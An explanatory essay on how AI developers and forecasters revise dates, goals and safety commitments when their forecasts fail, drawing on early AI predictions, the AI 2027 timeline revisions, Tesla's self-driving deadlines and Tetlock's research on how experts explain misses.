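# How AI organizations change their goals, deadlines and safety commitments when their forecasts fail

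## How forecasts become part of promises

AI organizations, from university laboratories in the 1950s to large companies today, say publicly what they will build, when they will build it and what they will do to keep it safe. These statements rest on forecasts of when a capability will arrive, what it will cost, how rivals and governments will behave, and whether anyone will be able to measure the result. The forecasts are often wrong, and when one fails, the organization usually changes a date, a goal, a definition, its stated purpose or a safety rule. Some of these changes are sensible corrections, and others free the organization from a promise just as the promise starts to cost money. To tell them apart, one has to know what kind of statement the organization originally made.

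### Forecast, target, commitment, mission

A forecast is a statement of what will happen and by when, sometimes with a probability. A target is a result that an organization says it is trying to reach by a date but does not promise. A commitment is a statement that the organization will or will not do something, made so that others can rely on it.

People who manage software projects have confused estimates, targets and commitments for decades. Steve McConnell, in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, observes that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan to hit a target they have already chosen. One of his examples of a target is a release that has to be stable in time for the holiday sales season. The company has a good reason to want the release by then, but that reason isn't evidence that it will be ready. He adds that a commitment need not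 equal the estimate. For example, a cautious manager who expects to finish in June may promise September.

Whether a statement is a commitment depends on what the listener may reasonably conclude from it. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard summary of American contract law reproduced by Open Casebook, defines a promise as a show of intention to act, or not to act, that justifies the other person in thinking the speaker is committed. A public safety pledge is not usually a contract, but the same idea applies. Companies can also say outright that they do not want anyone to rely on a statement. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, described the items on its new safety roadmap as public goals "rather than being hard commitments" and said it would openly grade its own progress on them. Those items are targets in the terms used here.

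A mission is an organization's stated purpose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This mission includes no date and nothing anyone could test next year. But a charity's mission also has legal weight, because a charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose.

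Suppose a company announces, "We will have an automated chemist by 2028 and will not release it without an outside safety test." The first half is both a forecast, since the engineers presumably think the machine is possible by then, and a target, since the company is trying to build it. The word "will" covers both, and an investor may even read it as a commitment. The second half is a commitment, and a regulator might decide not to write a rule about automated chemists because of it. The announcement does not include a mission, since the company has not said what it wants an automated chemist for.

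The sentence also depends on several unstated forecasts: that competent outside testers will exist in 2028, that their test will give a clear answer, that the company will be able to afford it, and that no rival will sell an untested chemist first. These are supporting assumptions, meaning forecasts about money, rivals, regulation or measurement on which a commitment depends. The date is also a supporting assumption, because the company agreed to the test when it thought it had a couple of years to arrange one.

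### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Real promises of this kind come mostly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. (SB 53, a California law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations.) Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release and what the company must do if it is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions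 for halting development.

OpenAI's framework, for example, rules out releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. This is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. It appeals to people who distrust forecasts because it contains no date, so OpenAI has to notice when a model becomes dangerous but does not have to predict it.

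Noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is harder than it sounds, and a company that makes an if-then commitment still relies on forecasts. It has to predict that its tests will show when this has happened, that it can build the safeguards by then, and that it will be able to wait if it hasn't built them.

### Late, early, or on time with something else missing

The familiar failure is a technology arriving later than forecast. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. If the invented company's chemist also arrives late, in 2035, the company misses its target and strains its funders' patience, but its safety commitment places no burden on it in the meantime because it has nothing to release.

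When a system arrives earlier than forecast, the safety commitment becomes harder to keep. Suppose the company finishes the chemist in 2026, before anyone has designed the outside test. It then has a product that it has promised not to sell. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It later confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

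OpenAI did not say that it had expected this ability later, so Astra was early only in the sense that it came before the safeguards were ready. This is the sense that matters for a safety commitment, because the company is equally unprepared whether the capability comes early or the safeguards come late. Capabilities also sometimes arrive earlier than forecast. The forecaster Eli Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests of AI models. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, records the remark in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

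A supporting assumption can also fail when the capability arrives on schedule. The chemist and the testers might both be ready in 2028, for example, but the test might be inconclusive. Anthropic named two disappointments of this kind when it rewrote the framework in which it had once promised to pause training if safeguards were not ready. Its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, and governments had moved slowly on AI safety while the models improved quickly. Anthropic had expected clearer thresholds, but it describes government action as something it had hoped for. Although a hope is weaker than a forecast, a commitment that depends on either is in trouble if it doesn't come true.

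### The most likely year and the median year

Calling an arrival late or early presupposes a date to compare it with, and a forecaster can honestly give more than one. Suppose someone assigns these chances to the arrival of the automated chemist:

| Year | Chance it arrives in that period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 22% | 30% |
| 2028 | 18% | 48% |
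| 2029 | 12% | 60% |
| 2030 | 9% | 69% |
| 2031 | 7% | 76% |
| 2032–2035 | 12% | 88% |
| After 2035, or never | 12% | |

The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, and no other year has a chance as high as 22%. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls early in 2029. So the forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year while thinking it 70% likely that 2027 will end without an automated chemist. The median is later than the mode because the machine cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed more or less indefinitely. The long tail of late dates pushes the median back without changing the mode.

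AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, was published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author's median forecast had already moved to 2028, but the team kept the story centered on 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change".

Confusing the most likely year with the median can make a revision look much bigger than it was. If the forecaster above pushes every date back by one year, the most likely year becomes 2028 and the median becomes early 2030. A reporter who compares the old most likely year, 2027, with the new median will write that the forecast slipped by three years, when it slipped by one. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its numbers this way. It also publishes a third figure, the date its computer model gives when every input is set to its median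 value. This date sometimes differs a good deal from the median of the model's simulated outcomes.

The median is a poor deadline for finishing a safety test, though it is a reasonable date to give a journalist. If a company planning a safeguard uses the median as its deadline and has the outside test ready at the start of 2029, it accepts a 48% chance that the chemist gets there first. Having the test ready by the start of 2027 cuts that chance to 8%.

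### What an organization can change

Once the forecast has missed, the invented company can revise its announcement in six ways.

- It can move the date, so that the chemist is now due in 2031.
- It can replace the goal, drop the chemist and sell software that writes up laboratory notes.
- It can redefine the target, and declare in 2028 that a program which plans reactions but cannot carry them out is an automated chemist.
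- It can rewrite its mission. A company founded to make chemistry safer now exists to make chemistry faster.
- It can let the pledge lapse. The chemist goes on sale, no outside test has taken place, and nobody at the company brings it up.
- It can loosen the condition: an internal test will do, or the outside test applies unless a rival has released first.

When a company has promised both a product and a safeguard by certain dates, who is affected by a missed forecast depends on which date it moves. Delaying the product disappoints investors, who knew they were taking a risk. If the company delays the safeguard but releases the product anyway, the risk falls on people who may never have heard of either.

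### Whether the failed forecast caused the change

An organization can revise a commitment without a forecast having failed. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, but this doesn't mean that eight forecasts failed. To judge whether a failed forecast led to a revision, it helps to ask what the organization forecast, what happened, what it changed, what reason it gave, and whether something else, such as money, competition, politics or a change of priorities, explains the revision better.

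The last question, whether the failed forecast caused the change, is the hardest. It depends on whether the organization would have made the same change if the forecast had come true. Timing is some help, because a change that comes a week after a rival's launch and two years after the failed forecast probably has more to do with the rival. It also helps if the organization named the assumption in advance, before it had a change to justify. The reason it gives afterwards is weaker evidence, because an organization that was losing customers as well as wrong about its forecast will tend to cite the forecast, which sounds more respectable. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification is useful evidence, but it may omit the reason that mattered most.

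Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security measures by May 15, 2026. This phase was an inventory of the components needed, with a preliminary look at costs and timelines. On May 5, Anthropic moved the date to September 30, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It said it had shifted the relevant resources to a broader security goal, from which it expected a larger safety benefit. It did not say that the inventory had proved harder than expected. The evidence suggests a change of priorities, so it would be a mistake to count the delay as a failed forecast. But in the same update, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks, one of the measures under study, were feasible within one to two years, and that forecast may have made the study easier to postpone.

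The other revision concerns Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. One roadmap goal, due on October 1, 2026, included a regular check of training data against the Constitution. Anthropic had assumed that the check would add something, but found that it "surfaced nothing beyond" what existing reviews already caught, so it stopped running the check routinely. The goal also included a thorough attempt to find holes in Anthropic's own arguments that its models are safe. Anthropic reported that it had done this less extensively than it intended, and it gave no reason. The work may have been harder than expected, or people may have been busy with something else. Anthropic retired the whole goal on October 19.

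## Deciding whether a forecast failed

If an organization says it changed its plans because a forecast failed, that explanation can be true only if the forecast did fail. Checking this takes more than confirming that the forecast date has passed. Some of the best-known forecasts in AI had dates but no agreed test, so whether they failed depends on how one reads a word or two.

### Six early forecasts

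*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains four predictions for the next ten years. Simon had read the paper at a banquet of operations researchers on November 14, 1957, so the ten years ended in November 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

Simon and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, each later made a broader forecast. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read both in context and dates Simon's to 1960. Other writers often date it to 1965, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

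| Forecast | Due | Position at the deadline | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | No program close to master strength | 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Minor results at best | Depends on the reading; by 2026 on any |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Computers composed, but critics had not broadly accepted the results | Perhaps the 1990s, with David Cope's composing programs |
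| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | A small minority were | Never |
| Machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" (Simon) | 1980 | Useful programs for narrow tasks | Not by 2026 |
| "Within a generation", few areas of intellect will be beyond machines (Minsky, 1967) | 1987–1997, if a generation is 20 to 30 years | Most areas still beyond them | Arguably the 2020s |

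Simon and Newell's chess forecast is easy to score because chess has a champion and a rating system. In October 1972, five years after the deadline, ACM SIGART's *SIGART Newsletter Number 36* (1972) listed the best program at about 1500 points and Bobby Fischer at 2824. Under the usual rating formula, a player that far behind can expect to score about one point in two thousand games. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov thirty years after the deadline. It never held the title, but Simon and Newell had made an exception for a computer barred by the rules, so they evidently cared about playing strength.

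Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would discover an important theorem is much harder to judge, because mathematicians can disagree about what is important, and "discover" might mean finding a proof or thinking of the statement. In the later 1960s an interactive program called SAM helped to settle a small open question in algebra. If that counts, the prediction was roughly on time. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-color theorem, which is certainly important, but people had devised the proof. In 1996 a program found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that a person had posed some sixty years earlier. By 2026 AI systems had met the prediction on any reading. The original wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the verdict ranges from about right to more than half a century late.

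Simon said in the same talk that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that "a competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. If one judge's opinion is enough, his prediction about music had already nearly come true when he made it.

Omitting six words from the psychology prediction changes whether it failed. The printed sentence includes the phrase "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", and as worded there, the prediction failed. The Conversable Economist extract stops at "qualitative statements". Almost any psychological theory fits that shortened version, so it succeeds trivially.

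### "Any work that a man can do"

Whether Simon's 1960 forecast failed depends on whether he was talking about human-level machines. If he was, it appears to have failed, since no machine of 1980 could clean a hotel room or interview a witness. Muehlhauser doubts that he was, because in the same passage Simon listed work in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

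This defence covers only part of Simon's forecast. He made two separate claims: "technologically", machines would be able to do any work, and "economically", people would still do some of it. Both could be true, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines do every job better. (A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still operate and leave him the typing.) But the technological claim was wrong, even if his account of the division of labor was accurate.

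To make the forecast easier to judge, a forecaster would have to define "any work". In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) suggested a machine that can do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as the median paid worker, with no more than six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. For someone interested in the job market, he suggested 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and no more than human cost. A machine that did 96% of occupations at a thousand times the human cost could meet the first definition but would fail the second.

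The words "few" and "substantially solved" create the same problem in Minsky's forecast that "any" does, and the forecast also lacks a firm date. But it failed by any ordinary definition of a generation, and Minsky seems to have lost confidence in it early. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the forecasts before their deadlines. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that early programs had succeeded on problems simple enough to solve with rules and searching, and that this gave no reason to expect success where people rely on a sense of what matters. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon.

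Dreyfus was right about the decade that followed, and the founders of the field were wrong, although they knew far more about the programs. But his criticism is no easier to score than Minsky's forecast, because it had no date and concerned what a whole approach could achieve. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack beat him, which delighted his opponents but did not refute his argument. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time, but says he can't be confident of this.

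Expertise in chess might have helped more than either philosophy or programming in judging the chess prediction. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who recalled seeing the articles behind the prediction and laughing "because I knew too much about chess". He also misremembered the talk as taking place in 1956, which is a good reason to score forecasts from the printed text rather than from memory.

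### A quotation Minsky disowned

Another forecast attributed to Minsky would be the clearest failure, if he made it. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978.

According to the histories that Muehlhauser collected, Minsky vehemently denied having said this when he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. He later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's creators, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

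Minsky's denial is more credible because he made it before anyone could show that the forecast was wrong, whereas a forecaster who disowns a date after it has passed has an obvious motive. Darrach also made verifiable mistakes, misspelling the name of the robot, Shakey, and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's later account of what he had believed is weaker evidence. He said that he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest endorsement Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. A sensible assessment would leave out the *Life* quotation and score the sentence Minsky himself published in 1967.

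### The trouble with collected predictions

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the bold ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to examine the whole record of AI forecasts, using a literature search that found 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's answer for a survey. If a forecast was for AI somewhat below or far above human level, he used its date without adjusting it.

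The resulting dates often differed by fifty years, even among experts. They also gave some support to the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). A date in that range makes the work sound relevant, with little risk that the predictor will be proved wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

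Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. But only 15 of the predictions had failed by then, and most of the others were about dates still in the future, so the study could measure disagreement much better than accuracy. Katja Grace (2016) also reported, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the public spreadsheet had a column for predictions based on "expert authority" but none for experts. "Expert authority" meant roughly that the predictor had relied on an expert's intuition, whether their own or someone else's. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this column as a list of experts, and they agreed that this was an error. As a result, five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, and the experts included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist.

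Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups differ, and the tendency to predict AI about twenty years ahead persists in a weaker form. However, Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the 10-to-25-year range is wider than the earlier one.

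AI Impacts, Grace's research group, cleaned the data further in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and it added some missing predictions, which left 65. It also objected to Armstrong's midpoints, because someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but the midpoint rule can put them fifty years apart.

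The cleaned data suggest that the pioneers were unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median for all predictions, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. People who volunteered a public prediction also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. It is therefore risky to judge the whole field by its pioneers or by people who volunteer predictions.

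### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results. "Median forecast" here means the middle answer among the forecasters.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly low |
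| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | High |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | Low |
| OSWorld: everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Low |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | High |

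(The second figure for two of the tests includes OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was getting under way.)

Unlike the early pioneers, who had expected too much, these forecasters more often expected too little. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their largest miss was on money, partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. But even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it, they would have reached only $19.2 billion.

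Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Forecasters usually score probabilities by the squared distance from the outcome, because a 30% forecast isn't simply wrong when the event happens. The squared errors here are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show that the respondents forecast no better than that, but the score becomes more reliable as questions accumulate.

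Most of these forecasts could be scored because the organizers had named the measure, supplied a starting value and fixed the closing date beforehand. Everyone answered the same questions, so nobody could later pick out only the memorable answers. Numerical answers also show how far off a forecast was. Many forecasters gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the true figure, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

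Simon and Newell could similarly have predicted that by November 14, 1967, a program would prove, without human hints, a statement from a list of open problems that three named mathematicians chose in 1957. That prediction would have been less exciting, but everyone would have known in 1967 whether it had come true.

Even carefully written questions could be hard to score. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so earlier and later scores are hard to compare. For FrontierMath, the starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but the final score came from Epoch AI, which had measured the model behind the 24% figure at about 19%.

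Scorable questions can also miss what people most want to know. A score above 1 on RE-Bench doesn't mean that AI can do a researcher's job, because real research is much messier than the test. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test results about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of results did little to show whose long-range forecast was better.

The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. The organizers could not score this question because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

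## Moving the deadline and keeping the goal

The simplest response to a missed date is postponement, which means setting a later date while keeping the same goal or predicted event. A company can postpone its own product, and a forecaster can push back the predicted date for a machine that someone else is building.

Forecasters who move a date back aren't necessarily admitting an error. The forecaster who expected an automated chemist put the median in early 2029, with a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. If 2028 begins with no chemist and no other news, her new median is the date that splits the remaining 70% in half, which is the middle of 2030. Her median has moved back by more than a year even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

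In the extreme case, a forecaster can honestly keep the date the same distance away forever. If a breakthrough has a 20% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already waited, the median forecast is always about three years away. But a forecaster who believes this shouldn't announce the breakthrough for next year, since the chance of it happening that year is only 20%.

The probability of arrival by a fixed year is more informative than the median arrival date. A forecaster who uses everything she knows cannot expect that probability to fall, because if she did, she should lower it today. It should sometimes rise and sometimes fall as news comes in. If outsiders can reliably predict that an organization will next revise its forecast to a later date, the organization is ignoring information they have noticed.

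### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people at every kind of mental work within about a year. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, one of his four co-authors, have both published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

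Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that basically everyone on the team considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it. The history of medians that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 covers only Kokotajlo and Lifland:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
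| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed his July change to corrections to the team's forecasting model and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Outside critics had found some of the model's faults. Lifland credits two of these critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, but rejects titotal's broader view that this sort of forecasting has little value. He attributed his November change to early results from a replacement model, which the team released at the end of December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

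Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved more than two years later in nine months, so his expected wait grew longer. But over a longer period his dates had mostly moved earlier. His forecasts imply a median of roughly 2070 in 2018, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027, so he has not always expected AGI in five years.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the delay. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, the reports compared the old most likely year with the date the new model gave for median inputs. Those inputs were Lifland's, which the project's website displayed by default, but the newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo.

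Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years, to December 2030, and his most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. A reader who compared the new median with the old most likely year would see a delay of three or four years. The team accepted some of the blame for this confusion, since it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It had already added a note to the scenario in November 2025 explaining the difference between the two measures, and it now changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs.

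The correction is fair, but it concerns the size of the delay. The newspapers were right that there had been one.

### The forecast moves earlier again

By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo could check their scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates how fast events had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. The overall result was about 0.65. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best actual score was 74.5%.

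A single figure for how fast events are moving relative to a forecast depends a good deal on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. When they treated every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They thought this was a worse indicator, but a less scrupulous team could have reported 84% as the main result.

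The next revisions brought the dates forward. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In another update on August 16, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier and estimated that events were running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

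The newest update, dated November 10, 2026, made a much larger move in the same direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

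Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The team converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest results, the team's own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

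The team then forecast the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending AI companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its model that matched the new speedup, the median was February 2027. The team looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and it warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

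Other forecasters reacted more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks many people were making changes they should have made months earlier. This is a serious criticism of a forecaster, because if the evidence was available in August, the November revision was partly predictable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step in the argument. METR's report is about automating AI research, but people who expect AGI much later often accept that this will happen. They doubt that an AI that is excellent at AI research will soon be excellent at everything else, because it may need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. METR's report has no evidence on how quickly those abilities would follow. The objection is strongest against the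 team's 35–65% chance of full AGI before 2028, and much weaker against its forecast of a superhuman researcher.

These revisions pass the test of direction because they went both ways, so always betting on another delay would not have made money. Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was somewhat below 50% when the scenario came out, and Lifland recalled it as about 20% in early 2026. By November, estimates within the group ranged from 35% to 65%. The group can still be criticized for changing its estimates too much in response to new evidence.

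### Tesla's self-driving dates

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and it began selling "Full Self-Driving" as an option, with the software to come later. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has been giving dates for that software ever since.

| What Musk said Tesla would do | Said in | Due by | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
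| Drive a car from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | October 2016 | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| Have more than a million robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | End of 2020 | None |
| Finish the basic functions for driving anywhere without a human | July 2020 | End of 2020 | Test software for a few customers, who had to supervise it |
| Make the car drive itself more reliably than a person | January 2021 | End of 2021 | Drivers still had to supervise |
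| Make self-driving safer than a human driver | January 2022 | End of 2022 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| Make self-driving better than a human driver | July 2023 | End of 2023 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| Let customers' cars drive unsupervised in Texas and California | October 2024 | End of 2025 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| Start a paid robotaxi service in Austin with nobody supervising in the car | January 2025 | June 2025 | A small paid service, with a Tesla employee in each car |
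| Offer robotaxis to half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with employees in the cars |
| Make robotaxis very widespread in the United States | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due in early December 2026 |

In the little over nine years between the first and last of these statements, the deadline slipped by exactly nine years. It was always between five and about twenty months away. The goals varied, and a service in Austin is much easier than a million robotaxis. But a customer who assumed that every date would slip would have been right, or nearly right, every time so far.

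If each of the nine dates that have passed had an even chance of being met, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of missing all nine would be one in 512. The outcomes weren't independent, because Tesla faced much the same technical problem each time, but that is a reason for it to have learned more from each miss.

Musk sometimes explained the delays. In July 2021 he wrote that he hadn't expected self-driving to be so hard, and that it required solving a large part of real-world AI. That is a good reason to revise a forecast, but the following January he again expected success within the year and said he would be "shocked" if Tesla failed.

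Tesla has made progress. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported that his car had driven from Los Angeles to the coast of South Carolina while he supervised from behind the wheel and never took over. In January 2026 Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car. The claim about hardware has held up less well, since Musk acknowledged in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had bought the option.

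Tesla also had commercial reasons to keep the date close. Its self-driving option cost as much as $15,000, and fewer people would pay that for a feature due in ten years. This helps explain why missing his dates did not make Musk more cautious, though it doesn't show that he disbelieved them. The AI Futures Project had a reputation at stake, but it was not selling a product that depended on its forecast.

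After customers sued, Tesla's lawyers argued in 2022 that failing to realize "a long-term, aspirational goal" was not fraud. They were describing the dates as what this report calls targets, but customers who had paid in advance for the feature had some reason to think the dates were commitments.

### How experts explain a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics professionally. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on roughly 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts. In 1988, for example, he asked specialists whether the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power five years later. In a 1999 article on part of this research, Tetlock reported that experts who were at least 80% confident were right only 45% of the time.

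He also wanted to know how experts changed their minds afterwards. For some questions, he asked them beforehand how sure they were of their own view of the situation, how likely each outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These answers determine, by Bayes' rule, how much an expert's confidence should change. For example, if an expert is 70% sure of her view, and the event that occurs had a 20% chance if she was right and a 60% chance if the rival view was right, her confidence should fall to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44%.

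Experts whose forecasts had succeeded moved roughly as far as their own numbers required. Those whose forecasts had failed moved much less, and they were more inclined to endorse reasons why the failure didn't count. Tetlock identified seven of these defences:

- The conditions attached to the forecast never held.
- An outside shock intervened.
- The event almost happened.
- Only the timing was off.
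- Politics is too unpredictable for the result to mean much.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
- Something unlikely simply happened.

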